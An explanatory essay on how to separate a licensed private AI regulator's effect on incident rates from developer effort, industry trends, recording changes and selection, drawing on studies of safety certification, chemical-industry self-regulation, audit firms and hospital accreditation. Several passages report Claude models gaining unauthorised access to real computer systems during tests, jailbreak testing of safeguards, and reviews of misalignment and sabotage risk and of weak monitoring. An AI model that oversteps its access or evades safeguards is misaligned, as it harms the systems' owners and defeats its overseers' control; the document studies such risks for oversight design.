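# Separating a private AI regulator's contribution from developer effort and industry trends

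## Licensed private regulators and the question of who gets the credit

A private AI regulator is a non-government organisation that a government licenses or designates to oversee companies that develop or deploy artificial intelligence. The companies usually choose their regulator and pay it. In September 2026, California enacted a law on such bodies, which it calls independent verification organisations (IVOs) (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026).

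The theory behind licensed private regulators holds that governments should judge them by results, which for safety means how rarely the AI systems under their oversight cause harm. But harm caused by a regulator's clients (the developers and deployers it oversees) may decrease for reasons other than the regulator's work. The clients' own engineers may have made their systems safer, or the technology may have improved across the industry. Working out the regulator's share is a problem of causal inference, the branch of statistics used to estimate the effect of an action.

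### The regulatory-market model

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) is the fullest statement of the theory. Gillian Hadfield is a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark works at the AI developer Anthropic. They begin by arguing that governments lack the technical knowledge to turn a demand such as "safe" or "fair" into requirements an engineer could follow. Industry has more of this knowledge, but companies and private standards bodies do not answer to voters for the value judgements in those requirements.

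Under the proposal, government sets the outcome it wants and private regulators devise the methods for achieving it. The outcome can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as public confidence in road safety. To get a licence, a regulator must show that its approach achieves the outcome. Every company in the regulated field must buy oversight from a licensed regulator, but it may choose which one and may switch. The regulator's power to impose requirements and fines comes partly from its contract with the company and partly from the government's authorisation. If the regulator later fails the government's tests, the government can suspend its licence, attach conditions to it or revoke it.

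Regulators in this scheme compete on cost and efficiency, not on how well they protect the public, because the licence is supposed to guarantee that protection. Developers have some reason to prefer a lenient regulator, and Hadfield and Clark accept that regulators might skimp on oversight to win business. Preventing this requires a government that can detect the skimping and is willing to act on it. Hadfield and Clark cite two cases where government supervision failed. Credit rating agencies had no formal government oversight before the 2008 financial crisis, and the US aviation regulator's supervision of Boeing was underfunded before the 737 MAX crashes. They hope supervision will be easier in a regulatory market, where a government might watch five or ten regulators instead of a thousand companies. They also concede that competition between regulators will be hard to sustain where only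 two or three companies build a given kind of AI.

### What a licensing authority has to find out

Hadfield and Clark give three examples of how a government could check a private regulator's work. In banking, officials could audit random samples of transactions from one regulator's clients and measure how much money laundering turns up. With drones, they could attack the software to test whether the regulator's procedures hold. With self-driving cars, they could track accidents and "assess the contribution of a particular regulator to excessive accidents or congestion".

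The bank audit measures the condition of the clients, and the attack on the drones measures the strength of a procedure. Only the self-driving example requires officials to work out how much of an outcome the regulator is responsible for, and the article offers no method for doing so. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2019), the first version of the proposal, contains the same sentence and also offers no method.

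A government could let a regulator keep its licence as long as its clients stay below a fixed accident rate. This would show whether the clients are safe enough, which the government has good reason to want to know, but not whether the regulator made them so. A regulator whose clients were careful from the start could pass while doing nothing, and one that took on reckless developers and halved their accidents could fail. Setting the threshold at the rate officials forecast for developers without oversight, and crediting the regulator for any lower rate, does not help much. The UK Government's *Quality in policy impact evaluation* lists the comparison of actual with predicted outcomes among the weaker designs, because the evaluator predicts what would have happened without the policy rather than measuring it.

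Counting the violations that a regulator catches is worse. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both eyes open*, built a game-theoretic model of a regulatory market. Regulators choose whether to pay for good detection, and AI companies see that choice before deciding how careful to be. If the government pays a bounty for each unsafe company caught, a vigilant regulator scares companies into behaving well, so it catches nobody and earns no bounty but still pays for its detection tools. Over time, regulators stop investing in detection and companies stop being careful. Bova and colleagues recommend that the government instead pay every regulator except those it finds to have missed unsafe behaviour. That works only if the government monitors developers itself.

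The model is simplified (its lax regulator detects nothing at all) and is not evidence of how real regulators behave, but it shows where a deterrent effect can come from. Some companies would be careful under any regulator and some would be reckless under any, so the quality of oversight does not change their conduct. The effect comes from companies whose care depends on which regulator oversees them, and a government cannot identify those companies from a count of violations.

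A licensing authority could also judge a private regulator without measuring its results. Hadfield and Freedman, in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, apply the model to IVOs and name three grounds for revoking a licence: the organisation's plan proves misleading, its independence is compromised, or technical change has made its methods obsolete. An official can check all three without estimating any effect on the clients. But an organisation could have an honest plan, full independence and modern methods, and still make no difference to how often its clients' systems fail.

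### Rates, counterfactuals and contributions

An incident rate is the number of recorded incidents divided by exposure. Exposure is the amount of use in which an incident could occur, which an evaluator might measure in sessions, users or agent-hours (the hours AI agents run). Dividing by exposure matters because use of AI can grow quickly. If a developer's systems go from 5 billion sessions a year to 10 billion while the rate drops from 40 incidents per billion sessions to 28, the count rises from 200 to 280 even though each session is safer.

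Serious incidents are rare, so an evaluator will often have to count precursor events instead. These are lesser failures or near misses, common enough to count, that people in the field think come before serious harm. For example, an AI agent might try to delete a customer's records without permission before a safeguard blocks it. The link to serious harm is an assumption, so a fall in precursor events is a good sign only to the extent that the assumption holds.

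The counterfactual is what would have happened to the same client over the same period without the regulator, or under another one. The regulator's contribution is the difference between what did happen and the counterfactual. If Y stands for the incident rate, then

contribution = Y(with regulator) − Y(without regulator).

A negative contribution is desirable because it means fewer incidents. The notation follows Holland's *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986), which also named the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference", that nobody can observe both terms for the same unit. A developer either had the regulator last year or did not, so the records contain only one of the two numbers and an evaluator has to estimate the other.

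Holland describes two ways of doing that. One is to assume that the unit would have stayed as it was, so that an earlier measurement can stand in for the missing one. People do this whenever they flick a switch and conclude that the switch turned on the light. That conclusion is safe in most cases, but not if the light has been going on and off by itself. The other way is to estimate an average effect over many units instead of the effect on one, by comparing the average outcome of those that had the treatment with the average outcome of those that did not. How the units came to be in each group then matters a great deal. Both ways rest on assumptions that we usually cannot test with the data.

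### Without this regulator, but with what instead?

Holland stresses that an effect is always relative to some alternative. Greenland (2005), in *Epidemiologic measures and policy formulation*, gives the example that smoking a pack a day can cause lung cancer relative to not smoking, and can prevent it relative to smoking two packs. Similarly, "without the regulator" can mean at least three things, and each leads to a different question.

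Does oversight by this regulator work better than no oversight? The counterfactual here is the same developers with nobody overseeing them. The answer would be useful to a developer deciding whether to join a voluntary scheme and to an insurer considering a discount for developers that join.

Whether regulator A does better than regulator B depends on how A's clients would have fared under B. In a compulsory market, this comparison bears most directly on licensing decisions, because if the government revokes A's licence, A's clients must move to another regulator and cannot go without one. The result can differ sharply from a comparison with no oversight. If A and B would each cut a developer's incident rate by a quarter, both are better than no oversight and neither is better than the other. If A would cut it by a tenth and B by a third, A is still better than no oversight, but its clients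 have more incidents than they would have had under B.

A legislature needs to know whether the whole licensing regime reduces harm compared with a world that has no government-set outcomes, no compulsory purchase and no market in oversight. The comparison includes every developer, whether or not it has a regulator yet. Adding up the contributions of individual regulators cannot answer this question. Competition for clients might make all regulators more lenient, or developers might improve in advance because they know oversight is coming. Comparing regulator A with regulator B cannot reveal an effect they share, so a difference of zero between them is consistent with either an excellent regime or a useless one.

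A minister who cites the good record of one regulator's clients as proof that the licensing law works is drawing a conclusion about all developers from one group of them. The minister has probably not established what caused the good record either.

### A 30% fall

In a hypothetical case, Regulator A begins to oversee a group of developers. Their systems produce 40 precursor events per billion sessions in the year before oversight starts and 28 in the year after. Regulator A reports this 30% drop on the first page of its application to renew its licence.

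Greenland's analysis of before-and-after comparisons shows what that figure is made of:

Y(with) − Y(before) = [Y(with) − Y(without)] + [Y(without) − Y(before)].

The left side is the observed change, −12. The first bracket on the right is the regulator's contribution. The second is the change that would have happened anyway, which Greenland calls confounding when someone mistakes the observed change for the effect. Both brackets contain the rate that would have occurred without Regulator A. Nobody observed that rate, and the records would be the same for any of the following values. If the rate would have stayed at 40, the whole fall of 12 is Regulator A's contribution. If it would have dropped to 28 anyway, the contribution is zero. If it would have risen to 46, Regulator A prevented 18 events per billion sessions, and if it would have dropped to 22, Regulator A added 6.

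Besides the regulator's own work, any of these could lie behind the fall, alone or together:

- The developers fixed the faults under plans that they had made before Regulator A arrived.
- A new generation of models fails less often, whoever oversees it.
- The whole industry changed, perhaps because a safety technique spread or because an accident elsewhere frightened everyone.
- Use shifted towards short, harmless sessions, which enlarge the exposure without making any risky task safer.
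- Clients now log fewer events, or define them more narrowly. The error can also run the other way: a regulator that looks harder will find more, and then a recorded fall of 30% understates the real one.
- The client with the worst record left for another regulator and took its events with it.
- The year before was unusually bad, and the rate went back to normal.

The last of these has a real precedent. In December 1955 the governor of Connecticut, Abraham Ribicoff, ordered a crackdown in which judges suspended speeders' licences for 30 days on a first offence. A few months later, according to Time's *Connecticut*, Ribicoff announced that traffic deaths in the first quarter of 1956 were nearly 15% lower than a year earlier, at 63. But Glass points out in *Analysis of Data on the Connecticut Speeding Crackdown as a Time-Series Quasi-Experiment* that in late 1955 the state's rate of traffic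 deaths had reached its highest level of the decade. After such a high, some fall is likely even if the governor does nothing. The crackdown may have saved lives as well, but the two totals Ribicoff compared can't show whether it did. The same doubt applies to Regulator A's 40 and 28, especially if the developers came under its oversight because they had just had a bad year.

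## What moves a developer's incident rate besides its regulator

Regulator A's 40 and 28 are events that its clients recorded, and a recorded count has three factors:

recorded incidents = exposure × hazard × share recorded.

Hazard is the true number of incidents per unit of exposure. The share recorded is the proportion of true incidents that end up in the data, or the probability that somebody notices a given incident and writes it down. Suppose a client's systems run 5 billion sessions in a year with a hazard of 80 precursor events per billion, and the client's logs record half of those events, or 200. Dividing by exposure gives the hazard multiplied by the share recorded, 80 × 0.5 = 40 per billion.

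Because the factors multiply, their proportional changes multiply too. The fall from 40 to 28, a ratio of 0.7, could have happened in several ways. Hazard may have fallen by 30%, from 80 to 56, while the share recorded stayed at 50%. Hazard may have halved, from 80 to 40, while the share recorded rose from 50% to 70%. Hazard may also have stayed at 80 while the share recorded fell to 35%. A regulator can influence each factor, but so can the developer, the rest of the industry, the users and, for public counts, the press.

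### More use, and different use

Public counts of AI incidents are rising steeply. The AI Incident Database, an open collection of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, lists 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 for 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The yearly count stayed below 100 until 2022. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, runs a separate monitor that automatically finds incidents in the news. The monitor's monthly count peaked at 435 in January 2026.

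The 55% increase in recorded incidents in 2025 may reflect growing use of AI rather than more dangerous technology. Generative AI reached 53% of the population within three years and 88% of organisations now use AI, according to ComplexDiscovery, a trade publication summarising the same Stanford report. If total use grew by more than 55% in 2025, recorded incidents per use fell. Neither database measures use, so calculating a rate from either count requires a denominator from elsewhere. The OECD monitor offers a partial denominator in the number of AI-related news events, and incidents have stayed at about the same share of these as its totals have grown. This is only partly reassuring, because the number of news events measures how much journalists write about AI, not how much people use it.

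A developer is better placed because it knows how many sessions it serves, but it still has to choose what to count, and the amount of work in a session changes over time. In late 2023, the most advanced models completed fewer than 5% of software tasks that would take a human expert an hour. By mid-2025, they completed more than 40%, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. One session with an agent can now contain far more work, and more chances to fail, than a session from a few years ago. Agent-hours are a better unit for such systems, though a faster model does more in an hour.

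The mix of uses also affects the incident rate. Take a developer whose chat sessions produce 10 precursor events per billion and whose agent sessions produce 200. If agents account for 5% of sessions, the overall rate is 19.5 per billion. If they account for 10% a year later, the rate is 29, an increase of almost half, although neither product has become less safe. An evaluator who knows the mix can correct for this by risk adjustment, which compares the recorded incidents with the number expected for those products and users.

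Dividing incidents by exposure can also hide part of the regulator's contribution. Suppose Regulator A persuades a client to release a new agent to 1 million people instead of 10 million while engineers fix known faults. This prevents nine-tenths of the incidents but leaves the rate per user unchanged. When the regulator changes exposure, the evaluator needs the incident count as well as the rate.

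### The developer's own work

Developers can quickly raise or lower the hazard. In July 2025, xAI relaxed the safety filters on its chatbot, Grok, and users soon shared examples of it producing antisemitic language and praising Hitler. According to Stanford HAI, xAI then removed the content and temporarily suspended Grok's text replies. A regulator's schedule would not explain either the rise in hazard or the fall that followed.

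Some of the best measurements of deliberate improvement come from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models. Its testers pose as attackers and look for a "universal jailbreak", a technique that gets a model to answer a wide range of requests its developer trained it to refuse. The institute compared two leading systems, released six months apart between 2024 and 2025, on requests for help with biological misuse. An expert broke the first system's safeguards in 10 minutes using a vulnerability that was already public. Breaking the second system's safeguards required a new attack and took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long.

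A 40-fold increase in the expert time needed to jailbreak a system doesn't imply a 40-fold drop in incidents, because nobody knows how many would-be attackers give up between ten minutes and seven hours, and the testers found a universal jailbreak for every system they tried. Two systems are also weak evidence of a trend. The institute does not name them, and it found that recent releases from different developers vary widely. Some were vulnerable to basic, widely available jailbreaks, while others took many hours to jailbreak. If the two systems came from different companies, part of the 40-fold increase is a difference between companies rather than six months of progress.

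The institute attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to the effort and resources that a company puts into building, testing and deploying them. General capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness across the models in a public attack competition (R² = 0.097), so safeguards do not automatically improve as models become more capable.

Regulators work mainly by getting developers to do things, so most of what a good regulator achieves will look like developer effort. It would therefore be a mistake to subtract the developer's effort from the fall in incidents and credit the regulator with only the remainder. If an inspection by Regulator A leads a client to build a monitoring system that it would not otherwise have built, the resulting fall in incidents is both the client's work and Regulator A's contribution. If the client had already scheduled the same system,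 Regulator A at most brought it forward by a few months.

A recent case shows how hard it could be to tell these two situations apart. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. A month later Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described changes the company had made since the disclosure. The company blamed the incidents on a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. California had not yet enacted its law on IVOs. If a licensed regulator had taken Anthropic on as a client on 1 August, a before-and-after comparison would have attributed the whole effect of those changes to the regulator.

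Two outside bodies, neither of them a licensed regulator, may also have influenced what Anthropic did. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported a further incident from its own testing of a Claude model, and Anthropic was planning an independent review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. An evaluator studying a private regulator would have to separate the influence of such bodies from the regulator's.

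### Progress across the industry

Many developers share some of the factors that lower the hazard. Resistance to biological misuse improved after several companies added layers of protection, including a safety training method from OpenAI and classifiers from Anthropic that monitor conversations in real time. Both companies have published their methods, so competitors can copy them under any regulator or none. An evaluator can control for such a trend with a comparison group, provided the group shares it.

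That condition is hard to meet because progress has been uneven. The UK AI Security Institute warns that improvement can look rapid or very muted depending on the systems and the type of misuse. Progress has been much slower outside biology. It has also been slower for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because users can easily remove the trained refusals and switch off any separate monitoring. If Regulator A's clients all keep their models on their own servers and the comparison group consists of open-weight developers, Regulator A would look effective even if it had done nothing all year.

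### Rising capability

More capable models can be more hazardous, since a model must be able to break into a computer before it can do so by mistake. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, the success rate on apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks rose from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50% for the latest models covered, from 2025. On tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet, the best scores rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. Greater capability probably also reduces simple errors, so a developer might see fewer botched tasks but more serious unauthorised actions in the same year. Its incident rate would then depend on which of these it counts.

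A developer's clean record can also reflect the limited capabilities of its models. Anthropic's August 2026 report on the risk from its own models raised its rating for misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to a blog post for cybersecurity readers, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to safeguards or alignment training. A year earlier, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) also agreed that the risk from earlier Claude models was low, partly because of their limited capabilities.

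If that judgement is right, Anthropic would probably have had no catastrophe in the period even with poor safeguards and no regulator checking them. Neither a private regulator nor the company's safety team could fairly take credit for the clean record. The record is also weak evidence about the next generation of models, because developers are working to remove the limits that kept the risk low.

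Jurkovic and colleagues based this judgement only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. Examples that the company withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggests. Their doubt about monitoring concerns the third factor, the share of incidents that anyone records.

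### Closer looking finds more

A detection effect is a change in recorded incidents caused by closer looking rather than by a change in how often incidents happen. Hospitals encountered it well before AI developers did. Some blood clots after surgery cause no obvious symptoms, so a hospital may find them only if it scans for them. In 2013, Bilimoria and colleagues reported in the medical journal JAMA that hospitals which scanned more recorded more clots. A low clot rate could therefore mean that a hospital seldom scanned, which made the rate an unreliable basis for choosing a hospital.

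Public AI incident counts also depend on how incidents are collected. The OECD monitor's six-month average at the start of 2026 was 326 incidents a month, nearly as many as the AI Incident Database recorded in the whole of 2025. Stanford HAI explains that human editors check each submission to the database, which improves the quality of its records but makes it slow and tilts it towards English-language media and highly visible cases. The editors also keep adding incidents to past years, so the count for a recent year may still rise. The OECD monitor draws on a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, so its counts depend on what news outlets choose to cover, which changes over time. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the reports into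 14 themes and finds that some take up a growing share of coverage while others decline or come and go.

In a survey that Stanford ran with the consultancy McKinsey, the share of organisations reporting AI incidents was 8% in both 2024 and 2025. But among the organisations that reported incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%.

An outside reviewer can raise a developer's recorded incident count just by asking for material. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an example involving the break-ins that the company disclosed in July. Anthropic had used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which Claude might have reached the internet, and had found three incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts, which staff came across in August while assembling files to share with METR. Those transcripts contained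 a fourth incident, from January. Preparing for METR's review therefore raised the recorded count by a third, though the actual number of break-ins had not changed.

A regulator that does its job well will often lead its clients to record a larger share of their incidents, which can hide a fall in the true number. Suppose true incidents among its clients fall from 100 to 70 with no change in use, while better logging raises the share recorded from 50% to 70%. Recorded incidents then fall only from 50 to 49. The table compares this case with two others.

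| True incidents | Share recorded | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 100 → 70 | 50% → 70% | 50 → 49 |
| 100 → 70 | 50% → 50% | 50 → 35 |
| 100 → 100 | 50% → 35% | 50 → 35 |

In the top row, clients became 30% safer, but the regulator's record barely improved. The other two rows end with identical records, although clients became safer in one and only recorded fewer of their incidents in the other. An authority that renewed licences based on recorded incidents would prefer the regulator in the bottom row to the one in the top row, and regulators would learn from that. The bounty scheme that Bova and colleagues modelled has the opposite fault, because a vigilant regulator there has too few catches to show rather than too many.

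The distortion is probably worst in the first year of oversight, when a new regulator introduces new logs and definitions. Once recording has stabilized, comparing the second year with the third is safer than comparing the year before oversight with the first, but it leaves out any improvement clients made in the first year.

### Keeping recording out of the result

One precaution is to have someone other than the regulator measure the outcome. The news-based databases are independent of regulators, but their cases are often hard to assign to a developer. Two of the three incidents that Stanford HAI picks out from 2025 are frauds, one using deepfake videos of the Chinese actor Jin Dong and the other using cloned websites of the retailer Joann Fabrics. Victims of such frauds can't tell whose model produced the fake video or website. Testing by a public body comes closer to what a licensing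 authority needs, because the same staff can attack every developer's systems with similar methods, as the UK AI Security Institute does. However, these tests measure how hard a safeguard is to break, not how often it fails in use.

Measurement by outsiders also depends on the terms of access. Anthropic could veto the October 2026 review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. A licensing authority would still want figures that the company being overseen cannot suppress.

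Another remedy is to make all developers log the same events in the same way. This would reduce differences in recording between one regulator's clients and another's, and if the rule took effect before oversight began, it would also make counts from before and after more comparable. Developers are a long way from this, since they do not yet report even test results on a common basis. Of seven leading models that Stanford HAI checked, only Claude Opus 4.5 came with results on more than two of the responsible-AI benchmarks Stanford HAI looked for. Logs are harder to standardise than tests. The developer of an open-weight model has no logs from copies that other people host, and a common rule cannot make a company log what its software fails to detect. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* discloses a gap in the company's classifiers that went unnoticed for eleven months, during which any count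 that relied on them would have been too low.

An evaluator can also audit how completely the client records incidents. Independent reviewers take a random sample of raw logs, search it as thoroughly as they can and check how many of the incidents they find were already in the client's record. If they find 20 and the client had recorded 10 of them, the share recorded is about 50%, and a record of 50 incidents implies about 100 true ones. But with only 20 incidents, the 95% confidence interval for that share runs from about 30% to 70%, so the true number could be from about 71 to 167, a range too wide to confirm a 30% improvement.

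If Regulator A's clients record 28 events per billion sessions and miss another 28, auditors would need to search about 360 million sessions to find even 20 events. AI has made searches on that scale possible. After the fourth break-in, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first pass flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. But an automated search finds only what its filters can detect, and in this case Anthropic was using its own model to look for that model's misconduct.

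Two independent searches of the same logs can be used to estimate how many incidents both missed. Suppose the first finds 30 incidents and the second finds 20, of which 15 were among the first 30. The first search found three-quarters of the second's incidents, so it probably catches about three-quarters of all incidents. That puts the total at about 40. The two searches together found 35, which leaves about 5 that both missed. This works only if an incident missed by one search is no more likely than any other to be missed by the second. If some incidents are harder for any search to find, the true total is higher than the estimate.

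The remaining option is to count only events so severe that somebody will notice them under any regulator, such as deaths or the failure of a public service. The share recorded is then close to 100% before and after oversight begins, so the detection effect largely disappears. Even a severe event can go unnoticed for months, however. The January break-in reached a real organisation's systems, and Anthropic did not find it until August. The larger difficulty is that severe events are rare. METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, would have been less confident that the risk was low if the model had not already been in public use for some weeks without a major incident. That reasoning is sensible, because a model with a high hazard would probably have caused one. But a few weeks without a major incident is too little evidence to distinguish a low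 hazard from one that is 30% lower.

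## Comparing regulators' clients with each other: selection and risk adjustment

Suppose that every developer now logs the same events equally well. A licensing authority could then publish a ranking of regulators by their clients' incident rates. If Regulator A's clients have 28 precursor events per billion sessions and Regulator B's have 50, A ranks higher, with 22 fewer events per billion sessions.

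The ranking is fair only if the two regulators began with similar clients, and they probably did not. A careful developer has little to fear from a strict regulator and may want its approval to impress customers, while a careless one will shop for leniency. Regulators can also turn risky developers away. Selection is the name for differences between regulators' clients that existed before oversight began. It enters the league table like this:

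observed gap = contribution + selection

28 − 50 = (28 − x) + (x − 50)

Here x is the rate that A's clients would have had under B, which nobody observes. If x is 35, A prevented 7 events per billion sessions and selection accounts for the other 15. If x is 28, A contributed nothing. If x is 20, A's clients would have been safer under B, even though A ranks first in the table.

### Safer before the certificate or after it

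Researchers have tried to separate the two parts for OHSAS 18001, a voluntary standard for managing safety at work that ISO 45001 has since replaced. Private bodies certify that a workplace has the required procedures, but they do not require any particular injury rate.

Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, linked certification records from 1995 to 2016 with injury figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. American workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones. Martin Cottam, who chairs the ISO committee for this field, described an earlier version of the research in *Organisational benefits of having a certified Occupational Health & Safety management system*, a podcast from LRQA, a certification company. That version covered about 1,300 certifications by ten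 bodies. Each additional injury or illness case was associated with 21% lower odds that a workplace would adopt the standard within two years.

Viswanathan and colleagues used matching to estimate what certification added. They estimated each workplace's propensity score, the probability that it would become certified given its recorded characteristics. They then compared the change in injuries at certified workplaces with the change at uncertified ones that had similar scores. By this estimate, certification reduced injury and illness cases by 20%. A company choosing a supplier can rely on the whole gap between certified and uncertified workplaces, because certified ones are safer on average whatever the cause, but an authority judging the certifier should count only the 20% reduction due to certification.

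In Denmark, the gap between certified and uncertified workplaces seems to have existed before certification. In *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work*, Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues (2024) compared 805 workplaces that adopted certified safety systems with 12,297 matched workplaces that did not. Adopters' risk of severe accidents was 14% lower than that of the matched workplaces two years before certification and 15% lower three years after. The margins of error are consistent with a further fall of perhaps 10% in adopters' relative risk, but a fall of 20% fits them poorly.

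Dyreborg and colleagues point out that the early gap could exist because safe workplaces sought certificates or because workplaces improved while preparing for the audit. If they improved in order to pass, the standard caused a gain that came before the certificate. Similarly, an AI developer could tighten its access controls so that a strict regulator will accept it. The regulator would have made that developer safer, but in the records the developer would appear to have been safe all along.

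Selection can also make certified firms look worse than others. *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019) analysed a survey of 5,147 Spanish firms and found certification more common in sectors with worse accident rates. Certified firms had 54 minor accidents per 1,000 employees against 62 in other firms, but 0.59 fatal accidents against 0.05. Only the difference in fatal accidents was statistically significant. That difference is more likely to arise because firms in dangerous trades are keener to be certified than because the standard causes deaths.

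### A programme that attracted the dirtier firms

The US chemical industry's trade association launched Responsible Care in 1989, after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to adopt more than 100 management practices, but before 2002 they did not need an outside body to certify that they had. A firm with a poor record could therefore join for the good publicity.

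King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. They predicted each plant's toxic emissions from its size and branch of the industry, then scored it by how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction. Firms with worse scores were more likely to be members. Members also improved more slowly than non-members, but the effect of membership was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. That test relied on the few firms that joined or left, as membership grew only from 130 firms in 1990 to 160 in 1996. The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the same period, so many members could have shown the public impressive before-and-after figures.

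Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, addressed selection with instrumental variables, which are factors that push a firm to join the programme but do not otherwise affect pollution at the plant under study. Their earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, membership becomes cheaper for the whole company, so its Louisiana plant may enter the programme for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. Using such variation across 3,278 plants, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%.

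In the draft, the simple trend went the other way, with pollution per employee falling by 11.8% a year at members' plants and by 2.6% at other plants. But the draft's estimate of the programme's effect differs from the published one. It put members' pollution per employee 3% to 5% above that of equivalent plants, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. Correcting for selection therefore gave different estimates even when the same two economists studied the same programme. They did not find in either version that the programme had reduced pollution.

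In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran also studied accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. Before adjustment, 1.59% of the programme members' plants had such an accident in a given year, compared with 1.12% of other plants. After correcting for selection, however, they estimated that membership had cut members' accidents by 69%.

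The 69% figure is open to doubt. It is statistically significant only at the 10% level. It also implies that without the programme 4.31% of member plants would have had an accident each year, nearly four times the actual rate among non-members. For a narrower category, accidents related to the programme's codes or to process safety, the same method gives 6.70%. The rate for one category cannot exceed the rate for all accidents, so the model's estimates of what would have happened without the programme cannot all be right. Membership may well have prevented accidents, but the 69% estimate is too unreliable to base a licence on.

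Responsible Care later introduced third-party certification, which brings it closer to the IVO model. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (2018) covers 1,136 plants from 1996 to 2010 and reports no statistically significant effect of the certification on accidents.

### The dispute over large audit firms

Companies choose and pay their auditors, as most developers would choose and pay a private regulator. For years, accounting researchers found that clients of the largest audit firms (the "Big N", currently four) had more reliable accounts than other companies. But large firms audit large companies, which differ from small ones in many ways.

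In 2011 Lawrence, Minutti-Meza and Zhang argued that most of the apparent advantage came from these differences. They measured audit quality indirectly, using discretionary accruals, the return investors demand for holding the company's shares, and the accuracy of analysts' forecasts. Discretionary accruals are the part of reported profit that depends on managers' judgement and that a statistical model cannot explain. Large discretionary accruals may be a sign of manipulated accounts.

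Cready (2020), in *The "Big N" Audit Quality Kerfuffle*, reexamined the results of Lawrence and colleagues. In a regression on all companies, the largest auditors' clients had discretionary accruals lower by 1.79% of assets. When they matched these clients with similar clients of smaller auditors, the difference shrank to about 0.18% and lost statistical significance. The advantage in the return investors demand fell from 0.37 percentage points to about 0.21 and also lost significance. Many accounting researchers took this to mean that the largest auditors were no better than the rest.

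DeFond, Erkens and Zhang (2017), in *Do Client Characteristics Really Drive the Big N Audit Quality Effect?*, objected that the result depended on the matching method. A researcher has to decide, for example, how close a match must be and how many matches each company may have. DeFond and colleagues tried random combinations of such choices, keeping only those that made the two groups similar on the recorded characteristics. In most of these combinations, the largest auditors still did better on most of the four quality measures.

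Lawrence and colleagues replied that even in those replications, matching had cut the difference in discretionary accruals by 61% to 83%. They also considered a difference of around 0.2% of assets too small to matter economically. DeFond and colleagues had put the threshold at 0.3% to 0.5%.

Cready argues that Lawrence and colleagues misread their result, because an estimate that is not statistically significant may still be large. Lawrence and colleagues' matched estimate for the return investors demand is consistent with no advantage, but also with an advantage of 0.62 percentage points, which is more than the unmatched estimate. Of the six comparisons Cready made between matched and unmatched estimates, two showed a clear and substantial reduction, and four were too imprecise to show whether matching made a difference. One of the two clear reductions was the fall from 1.79% to 0.18%. But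 an older study had found a difference of only 0.2% without matching, which would have left almost nothing for matching to remove.

Cready's statistical argument is stronger, but the size of the largest auditors' contribution is still uncertain, even though accounting researchers have thousands of companies to compare. An evaluator of AI regulators would have far fewer developers, and some would have no plausible match. If Regulator A oversees the only company with a model of a certain capability, the evaluator must either accept a poor match or leave out the client that probably matters most.

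### Hospitals and their accreditors

US hospitals can qualify for payment from Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, through review by a state agency or accreditation by a federally approved private body. This is close to a market in licensed regulators. In a 2018 BMJ paper, Lam and colleagues compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 state-reviewed ones, using records of about 4.2 million patients. Among patients admitted for common medical conditions, 10.2% died within 30 days at accredited hospitals and 10.6% at state-reviewed ones, a difference that did not meet the study's standard for statistical significance. For common operations, the death rate was 2.4% in both groups. Accredited hospitals readmitted a slightly smaller share of medical patients, 22.4% against 23.2%.

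These results suggest that private accreditors did about as well as state reviewers, if the adjustment for differences between the hospitals and their patients was good enough. They do not show that accreditation is useless, since state review is also oversight.

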